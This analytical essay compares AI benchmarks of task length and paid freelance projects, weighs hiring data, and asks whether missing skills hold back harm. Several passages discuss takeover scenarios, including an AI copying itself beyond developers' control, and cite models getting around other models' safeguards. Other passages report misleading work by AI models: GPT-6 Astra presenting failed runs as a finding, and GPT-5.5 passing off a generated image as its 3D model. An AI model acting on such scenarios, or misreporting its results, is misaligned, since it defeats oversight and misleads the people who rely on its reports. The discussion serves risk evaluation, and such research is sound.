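Longer tasks were only slightly harder. When a task took ten times as long, the log-odds of reaching a 7 fell by 0.27. From the average success rate of 60%, that is a drop of about 6.6 percentage points. About half of the 22 occupation groups showed no detectable decline with length. The steepest decline was in personal care and service, where the log-odds fell by 0.39.

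Success on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from 60% for the best models of mid-2024 to 70% for those of late 2025. The gains were about the same for short and long tasks, and broadly similar across occupations. Larger models, by contrast, outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks. If the trend over time continues, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task. They regard this as a fast scenario, since the growth in computing power behind recent progress may slow.

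### Putting the slopes in the same units

METR's and MIT's curves have the same form, so we can compare them once we express task length in tenfold steps for both. The table uses GPT-5's curve for METR's tasks and assumes that newer models shift it to the right without changing its slope. Nguyen and Fithian's results support this assumption, because on 11 of 12 measures, a single slope shared by all AI systems predicted held-out results better than separate slopes did.

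| | METR's tasks | MIT's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds when a task is ten times longer | 1.9 | 0.27 |
| Success on a tenfold longer task, starting from 60% | 19% | 53% |
| Time for the feasible task length to double | 4.3 months | 2.7 months |
| Rise in log-odds per year, at a fixed length | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| Time to go from 10% to 90% success, at a fixed length | 2.8 years | 12 years |

Mertens and colleagues make the comparison with a slope of 1.08, which they estimated from METR's earlier data. That is four times their own slope, while GPT-5's slope is seven times theirs. The estimate from METR's data is lower than GPT-5's slope, probably because a single curve for many models of very different ability is flatter than the curve of any one model.

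Comparing doubling times is misleading here, because the feasible task length doubles faster on MIT's tasks than on METR's, yet success at a fixed length rises less than a quarter as fast. Success on MIT's tasks barely falls as they get longer, so a small gain in success greatly increases the length a model can handle at a given success rate. With MIT's slope, the length at which a model succeeds half the time is about 140,000 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the ratio is 5.5. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in the success rate, and a time horizon gives little information about work of this kind.

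METR's "wave" also looks less sudden in the last row than the word suggests. At a doubling time of 131 days, average success on tasks of a given length takes almost three years to rise from 10% to 90%. This is much faster than the spread of the tractor or the dial telephone, but slow enough to track with regular tests.

### Why does length matter so much more in METR's tests?

On METR's tasks, a program checks whether the result works, and one wrong line of code can make it fail. MIT's raters judged a piece of writing. A staff memo with one weak paragraph may still be good enough to send, and a rater can't easily tell whether a proposed plan would work in practice. Extra chances to make a mistake therefore matter more in METR's tests than in MIT's.

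Raters' mistakes also make the difference in success rates between short and long tasks look smaller. If raters misjudge good and bad answers with the same probability *e*, the measured difference is the true one multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With a slope of 1.08, success would fall by 26 percentage points for a tenfold longer task. Shrinking that to 6.6 points would take an error rate of about 37%, which is hard to believe for raters who know the work. Rating errors could therefore explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

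The same goes for errors in reported durations. If a rater says a five-hour task takes one hour, the task's result counts towards the wrong part of the curve, and many such errors make the curve flatter. Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to flatten the slope from 1.08 to 0.27. They also tested whether METR's very short tasks, some of which take seconds, cause the difference. Without the shortest tasks, METR's slope falls only from 1.08 to 0.99.

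The selection of MIT's tasks probably matters more. GPT-4 screened out tasks for which language models are of little use. The researchers also had to put all the necessary information into the prompt, and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. An engineer may need twenty hours for a short safety report because she has to visit the site, take measurements and get records from colleagues. If the prompt includes the measurements and records, the model only has to write the report. The reported duration is then that of a much longer job than the model did, and the longest tasks may have had the most work removed.

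Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out work with files, software and other people. They add that a word limit would, if anything, make the curve steeper by hurting performance on long tasks. That argument is fair, but it doesn't apply to the information in the prompt, which helps most on tasks where people would spend longest gathering it.

The steps of METR's tasks also depend on one another more than those of many long office tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Many long office tasks are more like the set of mathematics problems. A report on twelve suppliers takes longer than one on two, but a mistake about the third supplier does little harm to the section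 on the ninth.

Data from AI companies suggest that AI performance on ordinary work can fall far below METR's curve, even in software and research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' figures for their internal work with an extrapolation of METR's chart. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's is about 9 minutes, which is 177 times shorter.

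Naam concludes that the charts badly overstate what AI can do. But a short 80% horizon (the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time) doesn't show that AI fails at most long tasks. If a quarter of all requests fail whatever their length, perhaps because they are unclear or impossible, success can't reach 80% even on the shortest ones. MIT's results fit this pattern. The best models' 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes, although they succeeded 60% to 70% of the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. The companies' figures are good evidence that AI is unreliable in daily work, but weaker evidence about how long a task it can sometimes finish.

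### Time horizons as chains of steps

Ududec's *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* treats a long task as *n* steps that must all go well enough. The chance of success is the product of each step's chance of going well enough, given that the earlier steps did. This is more general than the earlier chain of 32 independent steps, because a step's difficulty can depend on what came before.

The product becomes a sum if each step's chance π is replaced by its surprisal, −ln π, which is zero for a certain success and grows as success becomes less likely. The chance of completing the task is then e^(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of the surprisals. Ududec assumes that *S* grows roughly as a power of the number of steps. Leaving out the noise, this gives

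*p* = e^(−*c* × *n*^*k*),

where *c* is lower for better models and *k* describes how the risk builds up along the task. If *k* is 1, every step adds the same risk, as in Ord's account of a constant chance of failure per minute. If *k* is below 1, later steps add less.

One of three puzzles Ududec wanted to explain in METR's data is that the 80% horizon has grown at the same rate as the 50% horizon, although 80% seems a much harder standard. In the formula, the ratio between the two horizons is 3.1^(1/*k*) whatever the value of *c*, so both horizons grow at the same rate if newer models only reduce *c*. METR's logistic curve gives the same result if its slope stays constant, so the parallel growth is little evidence that tasks are chains.

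The ratio does depend on *k*. If the risk per step were constant, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 corresponds to a *k* of about 0.67, so a task ten times as long has 4.6 times the surprisal, not ten times. On MIT's tasks, a fall from 60% to 53.4% corresponds to only 1.23 times the surprisal. If every hour of those tasks carried the same risk of ruining the whole task, a model that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 0.6% of ten-hour tasks.

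A low *k* has several possible causes. Agents may notice and repair their mistakes, or long tasks may contain many easy steps. A mixture of easy and hard tasks also makes the risk appear to fall, because the long tasks that a model still completes are mostly the easy ones. Success rates alone can't separate these causes, and Ududec leaves open what exactly counts as a step.

The other two puzzles concern the errors of METR's curve. Some groups of models do better or worse than the curve predicts on the same tasks, and some groups of tasks are easier or harder than predicted for the same models. Ududec's version removes the pattern among models, but the pattern among tasks remains. It may reflect which tasks METR chose, since many belong to families of similar problems. But it could also mean that certain tasks require a skill that a task's length doesn't capture. A model that acquired such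 a skill would become able to do the whole group at about the same time, and the chain model can't predict when.

### Smooth averages, sudden jobs

An agent's success rate on an individual task can jump even if its average across tasks rises smoothly. On METR's tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate of roughly 50% at this length was mostly an average of tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't. If there were a hundred kinds of work of the same length, and each year agents went from always failing to always succeeding at eight more of them, the average would rise by eight points a year. But a person who does only one kind of work could see no progress for years and then a complete change.

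A flat curve can't rule out sudden jumps, because it shows only that a task's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Mertens and colleagues have better evidence against sudden change across whole groups of occupations, because AI improved at a similar pace in most groups. But they had only five models per example, so they couldn't follow a single task closely from failure to success.

Gradual gains at every task can also produce a sharp change in a job that requires all of them, as in the 32-step chain. Suppose a job consists of 20 essential tasks and AI's failures are independent. The first row of the table uses MIT's success rate for 1.5-hour tasks in late 2025, and the other two use the ends of the range projected for 2030.

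| Success at each task | Failed tasks per job, on average | Success at the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 88% | 2.4 | 8% |
| 97% | 0.6 | 54% |

Forecasts for the whole job are much less certain than forecasts for a single task. A nine-point range for single tasks in 2030 becomes a 46-point range for the whole job.

If performance on individual tasks improves at the pace of MIT's trend, the chance of completing the job rises from 10% to 90% in almost nine years. At the pace of the trend on METR's tasks, the same rise takes about two years. The job's success rate rises steeply relative to the score on each task, but on MIT's trend neither rises quickly over time.

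Like the 32-step calculation, this one is too pessimistic about AI if failures cluster in particular jobs or if people can correct the AI's work. A rating of 4 to 6 means an answer is useful after editing, so an answer below 7 doesn't necessarily ruin a job. The second column therefore matters more than the third for a firm with an editor.

The calculation is too optimistic in other respects. MIT's sample excludes tasks for which language models are of little use, and one such task can stop the whole job. MIT's tasks also came with the information needed to do them, which someone has to find in a real job. Twenty answers that are each barely good enough may also add up to work that no client would accept. Tests of complete paid projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, measure the result directly, without assuming that failures are independent.

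## Has AI begun to replace whole jobs, and how abruptly?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether AI can do a whole job by giving it 240 freelance projects that clients had already paid people to do. In October 2025 the best AI system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%. The effect on employment is much harder to see, because AI is only one of several possible causes of weak hiring.

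### 240 paid projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI developed the index. Each project includes the brief, the files the freelancer worked from, and the freelancer's finished work. The researchers bought most of the projects from experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633. In one project, the client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. In another, the freelancer animates a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company to match a recorded voiceover.

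Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall below professional standards. They therefore ask evaluators for a single judgment of the whole project, which makes the index an end-to-end test.

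Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Agreement this high could arise by chance, because nearly all the early work failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time.

The table combines scores from Scale AI's leaderboard with those in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

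| Period | AI system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
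| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The rise from 6 to 10 projects in the first few months could be luck, and so could the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The rises from 10 to 38 and from 43 to 99 are much too large for chance. Some news reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, that figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation.

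The index also includes a finer measure than the automation rate. Evaluators compare the work of two AI systems and choose the one that comes closer to completing the project, and the researchers turn these choices into Elo ratings like those in chess. Newer models already ranked steadily higher in 2025, when almost none of their work was good enough to sell. The automation rate alone would not have shown this progress.

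### Was it the model or the software around it?

Between February and July 2026 the evaluators changed much about the test besides the model, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes. AI systems now worked on a full computer desktop with more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

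Nobody published a score for an old model in the new software, so we can only estimate how much the model and the software each contributed. Opus 4.6 completed 10 projects in the older software, and Opus 4.8 completed 20 in the new. That doubling includes any improvement in the model, so the new software alone probably did no more than double the score. Fable 5 then completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with the same software. From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, the score therefore rose nearly fourfold, or almost two doublings. If the new software helped Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 equally, better models account for about one of those doublings, and for more if Opus 4.8 was itself better than Opus 4.6.

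Fable 5 may have gained more than Opus 4.8 from having its work reviewed, though, because a model has to be able to fix the faults a reviewer finds. An earlier upgrade to the test setup had achieved little. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the evaluators had installed more software and extended the original one-hour time limit before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still completed only about 4% of the projects.

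### When would a client try AI first?

Suppose a client gives every project to AI and hires a freelancer only when the result isn't good enough. At the average price of $633, this saves about $16 per project in freelancers' fees when AI succeeds 2.5% of the time, $100 when it succeeds 15.8% of the time, and $261 at 41.3%. The client saves money overall only if the AI's attempt and the time spent checking it cost less than that. If those costs were $150 per project, trying AI first would have lost money in July 2026 and saved money in November.

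The success rate rises through many values, but the client's decision changes at only one of them, as in the three-task firm described earlier. The calculation assumes that AI succeeds equally often at cheap and expensive projects, but Scale AI found the early successes mainly in sound effects, logos, advertising images, reports and data retrieval, some of which may be cheaper than average.

Checking an AI's work can be hard. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model with no surface textures, along with an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model but came from an image generator. A client would have had to open the model to notice the difference.

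The Center for AI Safety tried to automate this check with an AI judge. After the researchers adjusted the judge to match human decisions on older models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still track relative progress, but a client who relied on it would have paid for a lot of bad work. As long as AI judges accept this much bad work, a person who can recognise good work remains a bottleneck even in projects where AI does everything else.

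### Three tests, three very different scores

AI scored much higher on two other tests of professional work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, with tasks such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham of the research group Epoch AI compared the three tests in February 2026.

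| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 past freelance projects | 480 tasks devised by experts | 1,320 tasks devised by experts |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| How the work is scored | People compare it with a professional's | AI checks it against a list of facts | Experts compare it with a professional's |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

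On GDPval, experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professional's in 60% of cases and called it a tie in another 14%. Yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) described AI's economic effects in early 2026 as muted. If a high score on such tasks meant that AI could do the job, employers in dozens of occupations could have started replacing people by then.

Brand and Burnham point out that in all three tests the AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. It doesn't have to find out what the client really wants, ask for missing information or respond to criticism. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index provide only the files the task requires, while an office worker has to pick them out from everything else. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant and half-finished files, but even its tasks are unconnected to a company's other projects, policies or plans. If AI mastered all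 three tests, Brand and Burnham would expect professionals to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

They wrote this when the best APEX-Agents score was 30%. By autumn 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a revised version of the test. Their argument doesn't depend on the score, because even a high score leaves the excluded work untested. The Remote Labor Index has similar gaps, since it excludes physical work, work that requires client contact, and work whose success takes months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

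These gaps matter less for some freelancers than for employees. A freelance designer may do little besides make logos from written briefs, while the client already handles the planning and the final check. That client could replace the designer with AI without reorganising anything. An employer replacing a staff designer would also have to find someone to go to the meetings, remember what the boss disliked last year and answer the printer's questions. Freelance markets are therefore a good place to look first for signs that AI is replacing whole jobs.

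### Epoch tries to automate its own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, also tested AI agents on three of his own work tasks. They had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, write an article from supplied data, and copy a finished article into two publishing systems. They failed at all three. The website worked, but its forecasts were wrong. The article had so many small errors that even after about forty comments Ho preferred to start again. The copying, which takes Ho about two hours of dull work, went worst, and one agent invented the footnotes.

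Ho gave each task a 5% or 10% chance of being solved by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates between late 2027 and early 2029. He didn't expect to lose his job then, because new bottlenecks would appear. For example, if AI wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast than the staff do, an episode's quality would depend on the follow-up questions someone thinks of during the conversation. Ho suspects that people usually discover such bottlenecks only when they reach them, so forecasts that reduce a job to a few known tasks will tend to predict its automation too early.

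By October, Epoch had a larger set of tasks and scored AI's work against the requirements it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result. As with a chain of steps, a model that can meet most requirements separately will rarely meet all of them in the same piece of work.

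The missing 35% also included some of the hardest parts. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who used that report without checking it would have been worse off than with no report.

In November 2026, Kelly Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch's tasks and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees. By then, Fable 5.2 could complete two fifths of the freelance projects. The results are compatible because Epoch's tasks require a model to gather the context that a freelance brief supplies.

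Even so, Epoch's tests may make progress look slower than it is. Once Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on most first attempts, Epoch partly automated that step in its daily work and removed the task from the test. If a test drops every task that AI masters, AI will always fail the remaining ones. In that case, the number of dropped tasks measures replacement better than the score does. Epoch had dropped one task by October.

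### Jobs that nobody was hired for

In the United States, hiring slowed from 2022 onwards while layoffs stayed low. AI could contribute to this pattern, since a company that needs less human work can leave vacancies unfilled.

AI agents that do whole jobs can't have started the slowdown, because it began years before October 2025, when the best agent could complete only 6 of the 240 freelance projects. AI could still have contributed if it helped existing staff do more work, or if employers hired less because they expected it to improve.

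Other explanations fit as well. Many companies hired heavily during the pandemic and may have needed fewer new people afterwards. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, which made expansion more expensive.

Payroll records could help separate these explanations, because they show who joined and left each employer. If AI is the main cause, hiring should fall most in the occupations whose tasks AI does best, even among employees of the same company. High interest rates, by contrast, should affect companies that borrow heavily, whatever work their staff do.

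A hiring freeze also hides how abruptly employers decide. Suppose a company decides in a single day that it needs half as many analysts, but lays nobody off. If 10% of them leave each year and none are replaced, the company takes about six and a half years to reach the new number. Employment would fall gradually, even though new graduates immediately lost their chance of a job there. Horse breeders likewise cut back decades before most of the horses were gone. Entry-level job openings should therefore show a change of plan much earlier than total employment does.

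### Software developers

Fast replacement is most likely in software development, because the work is already digital, a computer can check much of it, and AI companies have a strong financial reason to automate it. Epoch AI puts the number of US software engineering jobs at about 1.7 million, with median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Total pay is therefore about nine times as large in software engineering as in writing.

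AI models have improved quickly at programming. On the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.1 scored 32.4% and Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days, test its own code, and direct more than a thousand other agents. In early 2026, Brand and Burnham already saw programmers moving from writing code to delegating it.

The share of code that AI writes, which people often cite as a measure of replacement, can approach 100% without removing any jobs. Suppose developers spend 40% of their time writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and fixing. If AI writes all the code and reviewing takes no longer than before, six developers can do the work of ten. But if cheaper software leads customers to order two thirds more of it, a company with ten developers still needs all of them.

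A developer's job is at greater risk once AI can also review and fix the code, because the developer's remaining work then shrinks quickly. Based on internal company figures that Naam collected, AI still seemed some way from this point in September 2026, since its reliability fell below 80% on tasks longer than about ten minutes. When one result in five fails, developers still have a lot of work to do finding the failures.

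Developers also differ in how much of their work is writing code. A beginner who mainly turns detailed instructions into small pieces of code has a narrower job than the senior colleague who writes the instructions and checks the result. The same AI system could make the senior developer more valuable and leave no reason to hire the beginner. In the first years, openings for beginners might disappear while total developer employment barely changes.

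### A slope in the projects, with a large step

Progress on the Remote Labor Index looks steadier when we convert the success rates into odds. At 2.5%, AI completed one project for every 39 it failed. At 41.3%, it completed one for every 1.4 it failed. The odds rose about 27-fold in a little over a year, doubling roughly every two and a half months. At that pace, success would go from 10% to 90% in about a year and a half. The same rise would take almost three years at the pace of METR's results and about twelve years at the pace of MIT's. Changes in software and budgets account for some of the difference, so the models alone have probably improved more slowly than the Remote Labor Index results suggest.

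The latest part of the rise came in one large step. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each completed between 43 and 51 projects, and then Fable 5.2 completed 99. Its scores on most other tests rose much less. On AA-Briefcase, which scores office work against a list of requirements, the score rose from 61.5% for Fable 5.1 to 66.1% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 was only slightly better than Fable 5.1 at meeting separate requirements but produced more than twice as many acceptable projects, as we would expect if many projects had been failing for only one or two reasons.

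One possible bottleneck was skill with space and movement, because the index contains many 3D, design and animation projects. In a simulated robotics test, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 39.4% for Opus 5.5 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Chart reading is a less likely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra scored almost as well on it as Fable 5.2 (71.0% against 73.4%) but completed half as many freelance projects. A comparison of so few models can only suggest where the bottleneck was.

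In the index's July 2026 results, AI succeeded about as often on projects that took freelancers a long time as on short ones, or slightly more often on the long ones. This fits badly with a simple chain of equally risky steps, in which longer projects should fail more often. The kind of work mattered more than the amount. AI could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet it couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. The results are closer to a weak-link pattern, in which one missing skill blocks a whole class of projects until a model acquires it.

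Hiring is weak, but it shows neither a sudden nor a gradual change that we can attribute to AI. Every model of production discussed earlier predicts small effects at this stage, when most jobs still contain tasks that AI can't do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, weak links limit total output, and in Gans and Goldfarb's, the worker moves to the remaining tasks and may earn more. Pay could help show whether AI is behind the weak hiring. If AI has taken over part of the work and customers don't want much more of it, hiring should fall while pay holds steady or rises for the people who do the remaining tasks. If demand for the work is weak for other reasons, pay should weaken along with hiring.

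## Do missing steps hold back harm as they hold back production?

Employers still need people for the parts of a job that AI can't do. Harmful projects can also include steps that AI can't do, and these might protect the public. They hold back harm less than they hold back production, though, because someone who wants to do damage can often get another person to supply the missing step and doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI.

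### When the last skill arrives

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, argues in *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* (2026) that this protection can disappear quickly. He starts from a story in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which an AI called Sable takes over the world by combining skills such as copying itself to computers outside its developers' control, designing a virus, persuading people and doing AI research. Critics objected that AI has improved gradually, so these skills wouldn't appear without warning. Lermen replies that even if an AI's general ability rises smoothly, say by one IQ point a day, it can go from outwitting people occasionally to doing so reliably within a fairly short period.

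His best example is programming. Claude 3.7 was somewhat useful to programmers in February 2025, and by November Opus 4.5 could do much of their work. Lermen sees only steady improvement between the two. METR's trend fits that reading, since nine months at its pace raises a success rate of 35% on tasks of a given length to about 65%. That may be enough to make a programmer delegate work they used to do themselves. (Lermen also cites horses and chess computers, where the change took longer than the account he quotes.)

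The argument assumes that a takeover requires all the skills, that the skills rise together, and that nobody else can supply a skill the AI lacks. Lermen defends only the second assumption. He thinks that all the skills depend on general intelligence and that none requires ability far above that of the best humans.

Suppose a plan needs one success from each of four skills, and each skill improves at the pace of METR's trend. If the skills improve together, the plan's chance of working rises from 10% to 90% in about 25 months. That is only somewhat faster than for a single skill, where the same rise takes about 33 months. A much more sudden change would require faster progress, or a plan that the AI could try repeatedly.

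### What people can learn in the meantime

The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the critics Lermen answers, sees great value in approaching superintelligence gradually. Rob Bensinger's *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) quotes his review of the book. MacAskill expects people to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and to learn along the way what the first superintelligent systems will be like. By the same reasoning, developers could study persuasion in a model that can't yet do AI research and prepare safeguards before a model has the full set of skills.

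Lermen accepts that the skills may arrive at different times, or in different models, but doubts that this would help much. If one skill lags, he argues, the others will be even stronger when it arrives. That may be true, but it affects how bad the danger is rather than how early evaluators can see it, because if one skill lags by three years, they have three more years to watch the others.

He also points out that nobody tracks every dangerous skill. Models have become fairly good at getting around other models' safeguards, for example, without specific training for it. If an untracked skill can replace a tracked one that the AI still lacks, evaluators who wait for the tracked skills will raise the alarm too late. A model that is poor at hacking, for instance, might talk an employee into giving it a password. If a takeover needs the untracked skill in addition to the tracked ones, those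 evaluators will raise the alarm too early.

Lermen's point about AI research is harder to answer. An AI that is good at AI research could help fix its own weaknesses, so its other skills might improve much faster than past trends suggest. MacAskill shares part of this concern. In a comment under Bensinger's post, he guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates. The 25-month rise would then take five to eight months.

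Bensinger compares gradual AI progress to a general's army growing by only one soldier a day, which makes the ruler feel safe from a coup. He argues that tests of a general who is too weak to succeed may not show what the same general would do with a large enough army. This is a good reason to distrust tests of an AI's intentions. But the ruler can count the soldiers and compare them with the palace guard, so the analogy gives no reason to think that tests of capability come too late. It even suggests that they could give warning in time, provided that the ruler knows how many soldiers a coup would take and the general can't recruit in secret.

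Lermen proposes an early warning sign. He expects AI to be able to do most AI research nine to twelve months after it has written a substantial AI research paper. His argument therefore allows for warning, though he doubts anyone would know how to use it.

### Twenty links and one break

Charles Jones, the economist who expects weak links to slow growth, thinks they could make AI more dangerous. In a June 2026 podcast that McDowell (2026) introduces for Stanford's business school, Jones imagines a chain of twenty links. If machines make seventeen infinitely strong, the other three still limit what the chain can hold, but anyone who wants to ruin it needs to break only one. In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones gives the hacking of the financial system or a virology laboratory as examples.

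His own production function shows how lopsided this is. Suppose a task earns a share *s* of income and an attack leaves only a fraction *c* of it working. With η as the substitution parameter from the weak-link model, output changes by a factor of

*Y*′/*Y* = (1 − *s* + *s* × *c*^η)^(1/η).

If a task earns 2% of income, roughly software's share, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3 (η ≈ −2.33), making the task infinitely productive raises output by 0.9%. An attack that stops 90% of the task cuts output by about half. At an elasticity of 0.5, the gain is 2% and the loss is 15%.

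The damage depends on how long the task is out of action. If output halves for a week, the country loses about 1% of a year's output, and less if firms can catch up later. Backups and spare equipment also limit the damage. Jones imagines attackers setting bank balances to zero, which would be a disaster for a bank without intact copies of its records but might cause only a week of serious disruption at a bank that has them.

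Jones at first found his slow growth simulations reassuring, because he thought that if weak links delayed the benefits of AI by twenty or thirty years, they would also delay an AI-designed virus. He then realised that an attacker may need only one weak link, and told the podcast he was probably more worried than he had been a year earlier. He added that Mythos had reinforced this.

A post by Future Economist, written after one of Jones's lectures in Berkeley, gives a related reason for the difference in timing. Most of the benefits require AI to do every task in a chain, while harm can come from limited use. Such use can do harm without attacking an essential link. For example, an AI that can write convincing fraudulent messages can help a scammer even if it can't do any other office task.

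### Attacks that are chains themselves

Breaking a single link may still take many steps, like the 32 in the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. Having several targets to choose from shortens the delay, just as the repeated attempts discussed earlier do. If the failure rate per step halves every four months, an attacker with twenty separate targets reaches a 50% chance of at least one success about nine months sooner than an attacker with one. The gain is smaller if the targets share the same defences or if a failed attempt on one alerts the others.

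The number of steps AI can do depends on the kind of harm. CSIS notes that entire cyber operations can take place online, so in principle AI could do every step. Propaganda needs an audience that trusts the source, and a language model can't create one just by generating text. A nuclear weapon requires material and facilities that few states have. Biological weapons also require materials and laboratory work, so a good design isn't enough. In the podcast, Jones worries about a terrorist who asks an AI to design a deadly virus, but he grants that making it might take a laboratory.

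Laboratory skill can also make up for unreliable AI. CSIS describes research from August 2026 in which AI models proposed genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers tested nearly 300 candidates, and 16 worked. An expert team could find the working designs by testing them, but a novice with the same models could not have used any of the designs.

When harm takes a long chain of steps, Jones's asymmetry favours defenders. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole project succeeds 35% of the time. A safeguard that lowers any one step's success rate to 10% lowers the project's to 4%. This works only if attackers can't bypass the safeguard, which is easier to ensure with scarce materials than with software. CSIS therefore recommends protecting physical chokepoints, including by screening customers who order synthetic DNA. But an update of the US screening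 framework, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later.

### A person for the hardest step

Lermen's argument assumes that nobody supplies the missing skill, but in misuse somebody often can. The table shows an invented project with nine fairly easy steps and one hard one. The skilled person is an expert only in the hard step, and the AI is good at the other nine.

| Who does the work | Each of the nine easier steps | The hardest step | Whole project |
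|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person alone | 30% | 90% | 0.002% |
| AI alone | 90% | 2% | 0.8% |
| AI, with the person on the hardest step | 90% | 90% | 35% |

If evaluators gave the AI ten attempts at the whole project, there would be a more than 90% chance that it failed every time. Yet with this AI's help, the skilled person's chance of success rises from about one in 56,000 to one in three. If the AI improves at every step at the pace of METR's trend, it will take a little over two years to reach a 35% chance of success by itself. An end-to-end test of the AI alone would therefore detect this danger about two years late, while component tests would already show that the AI can do nine of the ten steps.

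Human help makes the change less sudden than Lermen expects, because people with different skills become dangerous at different times, but it also makes the first danger arrive sooner. Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism adds to the effect, since a person who no longer has to do nine steps can spend all their time on the tenth.

Component tests help only if evaluators know which steps the attacker can already do. For this reason, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with a particular attacker. Its example is a software developer who works at a power plant or similar site and wants to attack it. Neither programming nor outside research on the target is a bottleneck for this person. But the developer may not be able to move from one computer to others on the network without setting off alarms, so evaluators should test whether AI supplies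 that ability. A test designed for an outsider would put too much weight on skills that the insider doesn't need.

Recruiting a skilled accomplice is difficult, because most experts would refuse and some would call the police, but no recruiting is needed if the expert is the one with the plan. Experts can also sell what they make. One scenario in Gekker and colleagues is a talented developer who uses AI to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, and sells it to several criminal groups. In the lecture *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) explained that any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a laptop or an apple. He meant this as the source of economic growth, but it applies equally to finished malicious software, whose buyers don't need any of the skills that went into it.

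### Firms have to reorganise first

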